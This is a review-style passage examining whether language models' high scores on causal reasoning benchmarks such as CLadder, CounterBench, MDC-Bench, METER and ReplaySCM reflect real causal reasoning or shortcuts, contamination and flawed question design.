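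Different models had trouble with different moves, so the puzzle's difficulty alone does not explain these failures. A second model might therefore catch mistakes that the first makes every time. This also implies that one unusual kind of link in a causal chain can matter more than dozens of ordinary ones.

### Learning to go beyond the training length

Huang, Wen and colleagues asked whether training on short chains can teach a model to write out longer ones. They proved that when a one-layer transformer learns to track a changing state, how far its reasoning extends depends on the kind of change.

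One kind of problem is like turning a dial with six positions. For any two positions, exactly one turn leads from the first to the second. After training on short problems of this kind, the model can solve much longer ones. The other kind is like following one card while someone shuffles five. Many different shuffles move a card from second place to fourth, so some of the model's attention goes to these similar cases instead of the relevant one. The model can then solve problems only up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

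Training a model on its own solutions can extend that range. The model solves problems twice as long as before, learns from those solutions, and can then solve problems twice as long again. Experiments with small transformers matched the theory in both cases.

Some causal chains fit the easier case. If every link either preserves or reverses an effect, as when more zorbin means more flen and more flen means less dral, the chain works like a dial with two positions. A blocker does not fit this pattern. When the dral is running, the ulm stays intact with or without tover, so the starting state can't be recovered from the result. The theorem does not cover blockers because it applies only to changes that can be undone.

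## Do high scores on causal benchmarks show causal reasoning?

The experiments in the last two sections mostly used facts, functions and proofs, which researchers can control precisely. Other tests use direct questions about causes. Current reasoning models score above 90% on CLadder, the best known of these tests. According to an October 2026 critique, however, the scores probably come from shortcuts, meaning surface patterns that predict the right answer, rather than from causal reasoning.

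### Knowing causes and working them out

Many causal benchmarks mix two kinds of question, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. Some questions, such as "Does smoking cause cancer?", test whether the model knows a fact. Others test whether it can reason from a causal structure that the question supplies, such as "Zorbin raises flen, and flen switches off the dral, so what does zorbin do to the dral?"

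Chi and colleagues' news questions, CausalProbe-2024, include a short passage but also draw on everyday knowledge. Corr2Cause, a 2023 benchmark by Jin and colleagues, removes everyday knowledge. Each problem lists which of several unnamed variables are correlated, and the model has to judge whether one must cause another. The 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested did little better than guessing, though all date from 2023 or earlier.

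A low score on a causal benchmark can reflect missing knowledge rather than missing reasoning. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the nouns in two benchmarks of everyday causes with placeholders such as X1. The average score of nine large open models fell from 92% to 62% on one benchmark and from 81% to 63% on the other. Yu and Zhou treat this as evidence that models rely on familiar words instead of causal structure. But in everyday questions, the words supply most of that structure. For example, nobody can say what happens when X1 falls on X2 without knowing whether X2 is a window or a pillow.

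CLadder avoids this problem by stating the causal graph and the relevant numbers in each question, so a model needs no outside facts (*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026).

### How CLadder builds a question

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is a program that writes questions. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes its parts, which work roughly like this:

1. The program chooses a small causal graph whose variables are all either true or false.
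2. It chooses a type of query and a set of probabilities.
3. A solver calculates the answer from the graph and the probabilities.
4. Templates turn everything into a short story that ends with a yes-or-no question.

There are ten types of query, spread over Pearl's three levels.

| Level | Query type | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Marginal probability | How likely is the outcome overall? |
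| Association | Correlation | Is the outcome more likely when another event has occurred? |
| Association | Explaining away | Once the effect is known, does learning of one cause make another less likely? |
| Intervention | Average treatment effect | Would bringing about the cause make the outcome more likely? |
| Intervention | Backdoor adjustment | Should one compare everyone together, or group by group? |
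| Intervention | Collider bias | Does a correlation within a selected group mean that one variable affects the other? |
| Counterfactual | Deterministic counterfactual | Under fixed rules, what would have happened otherwise? |
| Counterfactual | Effect of treatment on the treated | Did the treatment help the people who received it? |
| Counterfactual | Natural direct effect | How does the cause act if one ignores a given intermediate step? |
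| Counterfactual | Natural indirect effect | How does the cause act through that step alone? |

One item concerns a couple and an alarm clock. The husband affects the alarm directly, and he also affects whether his wife sets it. The story gives these probabilities:

| Husband sets the alarm | Wife sets the alarm | Chance that it rings |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 8% |
| No | Yes | 54% |
| Yes | No | 41% |
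| Yes | Yes | 86% |

The wife sets the alarm 74% of the time when her husband doesn't and 24% of the time when he does. The question is whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring if we disregard his effect through his wife. This is a natural direct effect, so the wife's behaviour stays as it would be without him, like cholesterol in the exercise example:

0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) ≈ 0.32

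The result is positive, so the answer is yes. His effect through his wife alone is about −0.23, because she often leaves the alarm to him. The answer to a question about that effect would be no, even though the story and numbers are the same.

### From near chance to above 90%

Guessing scores about 50% on CLadder, a causal benchmark. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 62% in 2023, or 70% with a prompt that set out the steps of a causal analysis. In its own tests, Qwen3-32B, a small reasoning model, scored 84% overall but 72% on counterfactuals. In an earlier study, three trained graduate students averaged 94.8% on a sample of 100 questions.

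*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used the program to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-3.5 scored 56% on them. GPT-5.5 scored 81% when it answered immediately and 95% when it reasoned first, about the same as the graduate students.

The questions were new, but CLadder's code and sample questions have been public since 2023, so the models may have learned the patterns the program uses to generate questions.

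### A random forest scores 87%

To find out how well a model could score using those habits alone, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program that takes a vote among many decision trees. They gave it only surface features of each question, such as its length, whether it contained phrases like "increase" or "less likely", and the first, second and last probabilities. They trained it on nine-tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with a different tenth held out each time. Across all the questions, it got 87% right.

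The generated questions contain several patterns that such a program can use. Many treatment-effect questions first give the chance of the outcome without the cause and then the chance with it. Comparing these two numbers and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease gives the right answer almost every time, even though some questions list as many as seven probabilities. In the easy version of CLadder, effects also run in a consistent direction, so knowing which story a question uses is often enough to answer it.

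In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Tesic and colleagues (2024) had earlier looked for simple features that predict benchmark answers, and found CLadder to be one of the least vulnerable benchmarks. But they used only single words and pairs of words as features, which can't represent whether one number is larger than another.

Language models also learn quickly from CLadder's questions. Clarke and colleagues chose four open models that had probably seen few or none of the questions. All four scored 52–64% before training, above 80% after training on 2,000 examples, and above 94% after 16,000. The larger models improved no faster than the smaller ones, which Clarke and colleagues consider a sign of shortcuts. It could also mean that CLadder requires only a few formulas, which even a small model can learn.

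They then deleted parts of the questions and tested five leading models again:

- Without the background statement, the causal graph or both, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.
- Without the first probability, the second, or all of them, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues had expected them to fall to 50%.

In a separate test, the researchers deleted one token at a time from the questions. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time, even with no tokens deleted.

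Clarke and colleagues conclude that models most likely get high scores because they have trained on CLadder's output and exploit its patterns. They add that leading models score near chance on CounterBench, a similar benchmark.

### When ignoring the graph is correct

The deletion tests are valid only if a model reasoning about causes would need the deleted parts, and often it wouldn't. In one CLadder question, the alarm rings for 66% of people who drink coffee and 42% of those who don't, and the model has to decide whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. If nothing influences both coffee drinking and the alarm, a statistician would answer by comparing the two percentages.

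This follows from one of Pearl's rules for replacing an intervention with an observation, which He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, set out in full. In the simplest case,

P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X)

where do(X) stands for an intervention on X. The rule holds if, after we erase every arrow that leaves X, no open path in the graph still connects X to Y. A model that compares the two percentages in such a case is using the right method, and deleting the graph shouldn't change its answer.

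The comparison can fail when a third factor influences both cause and effect, which is called confounding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that night-shift workers make up 90% of coffee drinkers and 20% of everyone else, and that their alarms ring as follows:

| Group | Coffee | No coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Night-shift workers | 70% | 74% |
| Others | 30% | 34% |
| Everyone | 66% | 42% |

If night work leads people to drink coffee and to set alarms, we have to compare within each group. Coffee then makes the alarm 4 points less likely to ring, so the answer is no. But if coffee enables people to work nights, it affects the alarm partly through night work. The overall comparison is then correct, and it shows that coffee makes the alarm 24 points more likely to ring, so the answer is yes. The two cases have identical numbers and differ only in the direction of one arrow, so without the graph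 nobody could do better than guess on a pair of questions like this.

Comparing the first two numbers gives the wrong answer on some CLadder questions. In one deliberately absurd story, assigning patients to a drug raises the share with low cholesterol from 71% to 76% and lowers the share who have a sister from 48% to 8%. The question is whether having a sister makes low cholesterol more likely, given that an unobserved factor may affect both. The standard method divides the change in the low-cholesterol share by the change in the share with a sister, 0.05 ÷ (−0.40) ≈ −0.13, so the answer is no, although the first two numbers suggest yes. The forest got 97% of the treatment-effect questions right, so such cases must be rare among them.

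Many other questions don't need a stated graph either. Over a third of the questions Clarke and colleagues generated are about association, which a reader can often work out from the probabilities alone. The wording may also reveal the graph. The alarm question includes the phrase "mediation effect through wife" and gives how often she sets the alarm in each case, so a reader could reconstruct the arrows without being told them.

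### What if the numbers are missing?

A careful reasoner could also score above 50% on questions that leave out a needed probability, though such a score looks more suspicious. Suppose a question asks which of two percentages is larger but gives only one. If that one is 90%, the missing one is probably smaller. If all percentages are equally likely, guessing this way is right 75% of the time.

In the alarm question, the answer can be determined without the first probability. Even if it were 100% instead of 8%, the direct effect would be about 0.08, which is still positive. Without the second probability, the answer would change only if it were above roughly 98%.

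This explanation no longer works once every probability is removed, but some questions, such as those about collider bias, never needed probabilities. In one that Vamosi and Forkert reproduce, talent and effort both help people get into elite institutions, and the correlation between the two is −0.66 among those admitted. The task is to say whether talent affects effort. The answer is no, because the correlation comes from looking only at people who got in, among whom those with less talent tend to have worked harder. The answer would be the same for any other correlation.

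Deterministic counterfactuals depend on fixed rules, not probabilities. These two types together make up 14% of Clarke and colleagues' questions. If the deletion left them intact, a model that answered them all correctly and the rest at random would score about 57%. That accounts for only part of the 11 to 21 points. The models probably gained the other points by relying on the familiar direction of each story or on the generator's patterns, neither of which is reasoning from the given structure. When a question needed the missing numbers, the right answer was "can't tell", but the test accepted only yes or no.

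### How much of the critique survives?

If leading models were using the same shortcuts as the forest, they should do well and badly on the same types of question. Clarke and colleagues' own results show a different pattern:

| Query type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, immediate answer | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 97% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
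| Effect of treatment on the treated | 99% | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 57% | 95% | 70% |
| Natural direct effect | 81% | 80% | 90% | 91% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 49% | 70% | 94% | 93% |
| All ten types | 87% | 81% | 95% | 94% |

Both reasoning models scored above 90% on deterministic counterfactuals, where the forest did no better than guessing, so they weren't using the forest's method on those questions. Collider bias questions have the simplest shortcut in the benchmark, since the answer depends only on whether the question contains "not". GPT-5.6 Sol still got 30% of them wrong, which is hard to explain if it had learned the generator's patterns thoroughly.

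GPT-5.5 also scored 24 points higher on deterministic counterfactuals when it reasoned before answering. If it were relying on a memorised surface pattern, it should do almost as well when answering immediately. However, a model could have learned from CLadder's examples how to work through each type of question, and it would then need the extra steps to apply that method.

The patterns in the stories don't explain GPT-5.5's score either. Clarke and colleagues tested it on a hard version of CLadder that reverses the usual direction of the effects, and on versions with invented words or absurd claims. It scored 94–95% on each.

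The brittleness test may also apply less to reasoning models. Clarke and colleagues appear to have run it on GPT-5.2 without reasoning, using marginal-probability questions, which require some arithmetic. GPT-5.2 got 75% of those right when it answered immediately and 99% when it reasoned first. A model that answers without working through the arithmetic may favor one answer only slightly, so a trivial change reverses it.

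The critique shows that a high CLadder score isn't enough to demonstrate causal reasoning. Scores should be compared with a baseline of 87%, not 50%, and nobody outside the companies can rule out that their models were trained on CLadder. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked. But their evidence doesn't make shortcuts the most likely explanation for the reasoning models' scores. Those models may well apply correct formulas to a familiar kind of problem, which is a real ability but only weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar kinds.

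To test more directly whether models use the numbers, *RE-IMAGINE* added a sentence that changed one of the probabilities. Accuracy fell by about 20%. But the models were older and had to answer with only "yes" or "no", so the result may not hold for models that reason before answering.

### Do invented names help or hurt?

Yu and Zhou also replaced the names in CLadder's stories with placeholders. Average scores on intervention questions fell from 62% to 54% for five small models and from 64% to 58% for nine large ones. Placeholders made almost no difference when the original words were invented. Yu and Zhou concluded that models answer from what they know about familiar words.

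Some of the loss may come from the replacement itself. In the coffee question, the program replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so the data say "drink coffee" while the question says "X2 coffee". Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some sentences became slightly ungrammatical but doubt that this explains the result. The models also had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3 points. GPT-5.5 scored 94% on Clarke and colleagues' invented-word questions, which suggests that the problem has largely disappeared in the best models.

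*CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect, with 18 models generally doing better on invented names. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite 1,200 CausalProbe-2024 questions for four tasks. Each task came in four versions, one of which replaced a real name with an invented one. Screening left 8,920 items.

| Task | Score from guessing | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4 |
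|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the original question | 25% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Say whether the passage contains enough information | 50% | 82% | 85% | 72% |
| Say whether a causal chain is valid | 50% | 59% | 56% | 77% |
| Grade an answer's correctness and reliability | 25% | 44% | 42% | 35% |

Li and colleagues interpret the low scores on causal chains as evidence that models reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. The other 15 models scored 43–53% on this task, no better than guessing.

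Claude's 59% is the average of 47–49% on the three versions with real names and 93% on the version with invented ones. Li and colleagues repeated the test three times and got the same result. They suggest that Claude avoids negative conclusions about real things, citing a passage about bad press for AI. That might explain wrong answers on a few questions, but probably not a gap of about 45 points on questions drawn from general news.

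GPT-5.1 scored higher overall with invented names only because of the grading task, where its score rose from about 35% to 60%. It did slightly worse with them on the other three tasks.

The grading task is also the least reliable. Li and colleagues measured agreement between human annotators on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, and regarded values above 0.8 as consistent. Agreement on the grading task was only 0.59–0.65. One published example has the verdict "Correct but prone to correctness", which isn't one of the four grades they define.

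Other items have problems too. In one published example with an invented name, GPT-5 changed "AI" to "SC" in the question but not in the passage. SC therefore never appears in the passage, yet according to the answer key, the passage contains enough information.

Even the chains marked valid are debatable. One runs from interest in AI to more media coverage, then to criticism of hype, and finally to a greater responsibility for the media to report accurately. In several versions, the passage says only that some experts want more balanced reporting, so a strict reader could reject the last link. When nearly every model scores close to 50% on short passages, a faulty answer key is as plausible an explanation as a failure to reason.

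The near-perfect scores on the original questions are no more informative. Li and colleagues suspect that the models had trained on the news articles. Their manual check probably also made the questions easier, since only 29–51% of GPT-5's items for this task passed, and those that failed included ambiguous questions.

### What would a sound test need?

The most useful change would be to write questions in pairs that differ only in one arrow of the graph, like the two versions of the coffee story. Any method that ignores the graph, such as always comparing the same two numbers, would then score 50%. If deleting the graph did not lower a model's score to about 50%, the researchers would know that something else was giving away the answer.

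Questions should also allow the answer "there isn't enough information", and for some questions that should be the correct answer. Otherwise, a model that invents a missing number gets the same mark as one that makes a sensible guess.

Researchers could check the method as well as the answer. He, Huang and colleagues built a program that takes the causal formula a model writes and searches for valid steps connecting it to the correct one. This is fairer than requiring identical text. On CLadder, exact matching accepted 58% of the formulas from one small model, while the program accepted 94%. Checking the formula also makes lucky guesses easier to spot, because a model can guess "yes" far more easily than a valid formula.

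Contamination is harder to prevent. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping both the generator and its questions private, or always comparing language models with a simple program trained on the public data. A private generator could still produce questions with patterns in them, so it would need the same comparison before anyone relied on its scores. If GPT-5 or another model writes the questions, people who haven't seen the answer key should be able to agree on the answers.

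A test could meet all these conditions and still use only small graphs. CLadder's stories usually have three or four variables, so we could not infer from a perfect score whether a model can follow a causal chain with a dozen links or with one blocker inside another.

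## What happens when causal questions get deeper or nested?

Other causal benchmarks vary the number of links, the number of changes to consider together, the level in Pearl's hierarchy, or how much of the causal structure the prompt reveals. Accuracy usually falls as the problems get harder, but chain length seems to explain little of the fall in these tests. One of the worst failures may come largely from how researchers asked the questions.

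### How effects combine along a chain

Suppose heavy rain raises the chance of a flooded road by 80 percentage points. A flooded road raises the chance of a late flour delivery by 50 points, and a late delivery raises the chance that a bakery closes for the day by 90. Rain then raises the chance that the bakery closes by

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36

To see why the effects multiply, take the first two links. Let r₁ be the chance of a flood with rain and r₀ the chance without it. Let a be the chance of a late delivery after a flood and b the chance without one. Then:

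- chance of a late delivery with rain = r₁a + (1 − r₁)b
- chance of a late delivery without rain = r₀a + (1 − r₀)b

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (r₁ − r₀)(a − b), the product of the two effects, or 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Treating these two links as one and multiplying by the effect of the third gives 0.36.

The rule works when every variable is yes or no and all of the rain's influence passes through each link in turn. If rain also kept customers at home, the product would leave out that effect. A link in which the cause prevents the effect counts as negative, so two such links in a row multiply to a positive effect, as when one event disables a guard that would have stopped another event.

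The right answer to a question about a long causal chain is often that the first event makes only a modest difference to the last, even when each link is strong. For example, if ten links each have a strength of 0.9, their strengths multiply to about 0.35.

Maasch and colleagues call the ability to work with such relationships compositional causal reasoning. It includes working backwards: if the whole effect is 0.36 and two of the links are 0.8 and 0.9, the missing link is 0.5. Their experiments tested only the forward direction, from the parts to the whole.

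They ask a model for the same quantity in different ways and check the answers for two properties:

- **Validity:** the answers match the true value.
- **Consistency:** the answers to equivalent questions match each other.

A model might put the whole effect at 0.2 and give three links that multiply to 0.2, but get at least one link wrong. Its answers would be consistent but not valid. Another model might give the right links but the wrong total, which means it combined them incorrectly. Checking consistency and validity separately therefore helps to show whether a model's errors come from the links themselves or from how it combines them.

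Valid answers to an exact logic problem are always consistent with each other, but valid estimates may not be. For instance, 0.33 and 0.39 are both within 0.04 of the true value, 0.36, but they are 0.06 apart.

Among other quantities, Maasch and colleagues used the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient for an effect, meaning that the effect would happen with the cause and not without it. If the cause doesn't prevent the effect in any individual case, this probability equals the difference calculated above. On 36% of days, then, the bakery would close if it rained and stay open if it didn't.

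They gave a single maths word problem to seven models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families, with and without chain-of-thought prompts, and found that errors grew with path complexity for every model except o1. This is direct evidence that the older models had trouble with more complex paths, but weaker evidence about reasoning models, because the problem may have been too easy to show where o1 begins to fail.

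### CounterBench

CounterBench (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) has about 1,000 questions on causal systems of five to nine events with nonsense names. There are five types of question. Basic questions change one event. The other types add an observation, change several events together, involve a common cause ("backdoor" questions), or nest one counterfactual inside another.

GPT-4o scored 53% with a plain prompt, barely better than guessing, and 76% with a prompt that set out the steps of a causal analysis. Chen and colleagues' method, CoIn, guides a model through the events step by step and has it backtrack when necessary. Some models reached about 90% with it. People scored 97.75% after a calibration step.

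GPT-4o gained 23 points from the prompt alone, so it could follow many of the chains it had originally failed, but did so only when told how.

Models did worst on the backdoor questions, not the nested ones, so nesting was not the main obstacle either. A nested question may require only two changes, one after the other, and a model that can recompute a chain once can do it again. In a backdoor question, the common cause affects the outcome by more than one route, and the model has to keep track of each.

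CoIn may also suit this kind of question better than others. *The Illusion of What If*, a 2026 paper on open-ended "what if" questions, found that CoIn raised GPT-5.5's score on them by only 1.35 points out of 100.

### Why did newer models score 50%?

Clarke and colleagues reran CounterBench on newer models and took the near-chance scores as evidence that high scores on CLadder don't carry over to similar questions. But *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports CounterBench scores of 77% to 86% for six leading models.

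| System | Tested by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | Chen and colleagues | 53% |
| GPT-4o, causal prompt | Chen and colleagues | 76% |
| GPT-4o | Clarke and colleagues | 52% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | Clarke and colleagues | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | *The Illusion of What If* | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, immediate answer | Clarke and colleagues | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | Clarke and colleagues | 52% |
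| Random forest | Clarke and colleagues | 79% |

GPT-5.5 can't be both unable to answer these questions and right 84% of the time, so something in the set-up must differ. Clarke and colleagues' results also point to the set-up. Their 11 models, from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-5.6 Sol, all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, whereas strong models normally beat weak ones on hard questions, and reasoning normally helps at least a little. GPT-5.5 had also scored 94% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which are much the same task.

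The wording of the prompts is one likely explanation. As in the zorbin story, a counterfactual has a definite answer only if nothing else could have caused the effect. The full prompts that Chen and colleagues print rule out other causes by stating that events happen "without any unmentioned factors", but their shorter question templates omit this clause. Clarke and colleagues used what they call a "one-word prompt" for the commercial models but don't give its wording, so it is unclear whether those models were given the clause.

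The clause matters most when a conclusion depends on something not happening. One of Chen and colleagues' examples includes the link "not Druk causes Plog". The clause means that Plog happens only when Druk does not, whereas without it Plog might also happen when Druk does.

Such a link can also come later in a chain. Suppose zorbin causes flen, and the absence of flen causes a dral. Would there be a dral if there had been no zorbin? With the clause, the answer is yes, because without zorbin there is no flen. Without the clause, a cautious reader may object that something else could have caused flen. The dral is then possible but not guaranteed, and a reader who has to answer yes or no might choose no.

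A calculation shows how much damage this could do. Take a chain of n links, each equally likely to start from an event or from its absence, and remove the first event. With the clause, the last event happens in half of all such chains. The cautious reader says yes only when the last event is guaranteed, which requires each link in turn to produce the event that sets off the next. Only one of the 2ⁿ possible chains does this. The reader is right about all the chains where the answer is no, but about only that one chain where it is yes, for an expected score of

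1/2 + 1/2ⁿ

This is about 56% with five events (four links) and 50.4% with nine. A reader who makes no mistakes in logic could therefore score close to chance, and closer as the chains grow. These figures are only an illustration, because CounterBench's questions have a different mix of links and structures.

Unclear wording may be only part of the explanation. Most people forced to answer yes or no would probably assume that the story mentions every relevant cause, and models might do the same. A small model that scores 50% may be guessing. GPT-4o also did badly with a plain prompt in the original study, apparently with the clause in place. A mistake in how the retest collected or marked the answers would also produce uniform scores near 50%. Counting how often each model answered yes, and repeating the test with and without the clause, would help distinguish between these explanations.

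Clarke and colleagues present the random forest's 79% as a case of shortcuts learned on CLadder transferring to CounterBench. This result is also puzzling, because the forest had done no better than guessing on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, the closest match to CounterBench. Four small language models also improved after training on 4,000 examples, from about 50% to between 59% and 72%.

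A random forest using only surface features got 79% of the answers right, so CounterBench has surface patterns of its own. That makes the language models' scores of 77–86% less impressive, but the scores still show that current models do better than guessing when the names are unfamiliar and the chain is several links long.

### Longer chains and combined actions

For *MDC-Bench*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model read the introductions of research preprints in seven fields, including engineering, medicine and the arts, and write 8,422 multiple-choice questions about the causal chains it found. In a typical question, the model being tested reads background that leaves out the chain, then chooses which of four outcomes a given event most strongly causes.

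Other questions involve intervening in the causal chain. For example, a salty diet raises blood pressure, which raises the risk of heart disease, and blood pressure medication lowers that risk. A compound question adds a second factor, such as continuing to eat salty, oily food while taking the medication. In a decision question, the model must choose the action, or combination of actions, that would prevent a bad outcome.

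Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode on had the highest average score. Wang and colleagues counted chains of up to four as short and anything above that as long.

| Task | Short chains | Long chains |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from cause to effect, or back | 82.1% | 78.5% |
| Intervention | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Decision | 90.5% | 87.0% |
| Counterfactual | 78.3% | 77.9% |

Longer chains lowered Claude's accuracy by at most about four points, and on interventions its accuracy rose slightly. Combining actions lowered its accuracy on decisions much more, from 91.8% for single decisions to 75.8% for compound ones. On interventions, where Claude is given the actions and has to predict only the result, accuracy on single and compound questions differed by less than three points.

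The arrangement of the links also made a small difference. Claude scored 86.3% on questions with chains, 83.4% on those where one cause has two effects, and 82.8% on those where two causes share an effect. These groups overlap because many questions combine several arrangements.

The small cost of length is less reassuring than it looks, because a model may be able to answer without following the chain. One published question asks which outcome has the strongest causal relationship with using AI to catalogue library books. The options are:

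- more efficient and sophisticated information management
- the elimination of traditional librarian roles
- the elimination of unequal access to information worldwide
- a transformation of human learning and thinking

The first option is correct, and anyone can pick it because it is the least extreme claim. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their wrong options may be too improbable.

In a harder version of the test, the model has to choose the two strongest effects. For the library question, the answer key puts the loss of librarians' jobs second. Random guessing would be right one time in six, and Claude was right 59% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that models don't understand causation deeply. But DeepSeek-R1, which appears to be the model that wrote the questions, scored only 56%. If it often disagrees with its own answer key when ranking unlikely effects, a low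 score here probably reflects vague questions as much as poor reasoning.

Vagueness may also explain part of the drop on compound decisions. Whether medication outweighs a salty diet depends on the dose and the amount of salt, and a short question rarely gives either. The model then has to guess the size of each effect, which no rule supplies. CounterBench has a different problem, because a single clause would settle the answer there.

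We also can't tell from MDC-Bench how long the chains in each model's training data were. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, a paper from December 2025, addressed this by training models and then testing them on deeper chains than they had trained on. It compared two kinds of transformer. A decoder, the design behind chatbots, processes each token using only the text up to that point, while an encoder also uses the text that follows. Encoders trained for the task did better on unfamiliar tests than decoders did, though large decoders matched or surpassed them. Reading in both directions may help when a question lists the links out of order. But an encoder doesn't write out its reasoning, so the comparison is better evidence about reasoning without written steps than about what a reasoning model can do.

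### The same story at three levels

A causal question can also become harder without extra links, by moving up Pearl's levels. In CLadder and most other benchmarks, the questions at each level come with different stories, so a drop in performance between levels might just mean that some stories are harder. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking one question at each level about each of 4,145 short passages.

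In one example, a patient has a blocked artery that damages the heart over four hours. The lowest-level question, which Li and colleagues call causal discovery, asks what caused the reduced blood supply, and the passage states the answer. The intervention question asks what will happen if doctors open the artery. The counterfactual question asks whether the damage would have been smaller if the initial screening had detected the blockage. Each question has five answer options.

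| | Causal discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points lower on the highest level than on the lowest, while people scored 5 points lower. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did as well as one eight times larger at finding a stated cause, but it was 18 points behind on the other two levels.

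Li and colleagues designed the wrong options to reveal what kind of mistake a model makes. A wrong option might be true but irrelevant, reverse cause and effect, contradict the passage, or add something the passage doesn't support. For example, an option saying that the procedure would halve the patient's risk of death would be unsupported, because the passage gives no such figure.

When Gemini 3 Flash made mistakes about stated causes, it most often chose an irrelevant fact (46% of errors). For counterfactuals, that share fell to 16%, while unsupported claims rose from 29% to 51% of errors. The number of irrelevant choices still rose slightly, from roughly 190 to 230, but the number of unsupported claims rose much more, from about 120 to about 700.

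The researchers found a possible reason inside Qwen3-4B. They estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the model's choice, and the relevant evidence contributed less at the higher levels. When the model answered correctly, the evidence's average contribution score was 0.169 for causal discovery and 0.110 for counterfactuals. Marking the evidence separately in the prompt raised accuracy by 3 points for causal discovery, 2.5 for interventions and 4.6 for counterfactuals, which closed only a small part of the gap.

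The choice of event pairs may exaggerate the gap between levels. To stop models from answering from memory, Li and colleagues kept only pairs that three leading models rated as unrelated without the passage. A model's general knowledge therefore tends to favor the wrong answer. This should do little harm when the passage states the cause outright, but more when the model has to use the link to make a prediction.

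The answer keys also come from different sources. The lowest level uses causes that human annotators identified in earlier datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers for the other two levels, and people then checked them. Some of these answers depend on unstated assumptions. In the heart example, detecting the blockage would have reduced the damage only if doctors had also treated it promptly.

But people got 91% of the counterfactual questions right, so ambiguity can explain at most a modest part of Gemini 3 Pro's 27% error rate. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised its score to 77.5%, which suggests that some errors occurred because the original prompt didn't make clear what kind of answer the test required. The rest looks like a real weakness in reasoning from a hypothetical change. Length and nesting don't explain this weakness, because every question starts from a single cause-and-effect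 pair.

### Working out hidden rules

In the studies so far, the causal links have been in the prompt or in published research. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) instead had language models work out the rules from data. Each problem has a hidden structural causal model whose variables are all 0 or 1. The prompt gives tables of results from several interventions, and the language model has to write a rule for every variable that has causes. A program then runs these rules to check whether they reproduce the tables and the results of interventions the language model hasn't seen.

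For example, suppose Y is 1 when R is 0, and setting R to 1 changes Y to 0. The rule "Y = not R" reproduces both results, and "Y = R" reproduces neither. Real problems have more variables, and a rule can combine several of them.

This scoring method avoids most problems with wording. The model can't earn points by guessing "yes", and any set of rules that behaves correctly is accepted, even if it is written differently from the original.

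Batzoglou used several versions of the same 100 hidden systems. The easiest version gives the order in which the variables depend on one another, and the next gives only part of it. Harder versions hide the order, and the hardest also hides which variables are roots (variables with no causes inside the system). The table shows how often each model's rules reproduced all the data in the prompt.

| | Order given | Part of the order given | Order hidden | Order and roots hidden |
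|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 60% | 62% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 42% | 28% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 28% | 11% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 35% | 21% | 2% |

Hiding the order made Claude and Gemini perform much worse but made no clear difference to GPT-5.4. Hiding the roots made every model perform worse. A conventional search program still found rules that fitted the data in 95% of the hardest problems, so the data contained enough information. The language models had to answer without tools, so they couldn't run such a search.

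Most failed answers were nearly right. In the full set of 250 problems with hidden order, GPT-5.4 identified exactly the right direct causes for 74% of variables, but it did so for every variable in a problem only 28% of the time. Independent errors would produce roughly the same result. If a problem had four variables with causes, a 74% success rate on each would give a complete set about 30% of the time. Models that found the right causes for every variable usually got the rules right too.

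Models did far better when they didn't have to discover the structure. In another task, Batzoglou gave them a correct set of rules and asked for a different set that also fitted the data, plus an experiment to tell the two apart. On the problems with hidden order, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 95% of the time, although it had found fitting rules for only 11% of the same systems. A model may therefore handle a new causal system well when given a description of it, yet fail to work out the same system from evidence.

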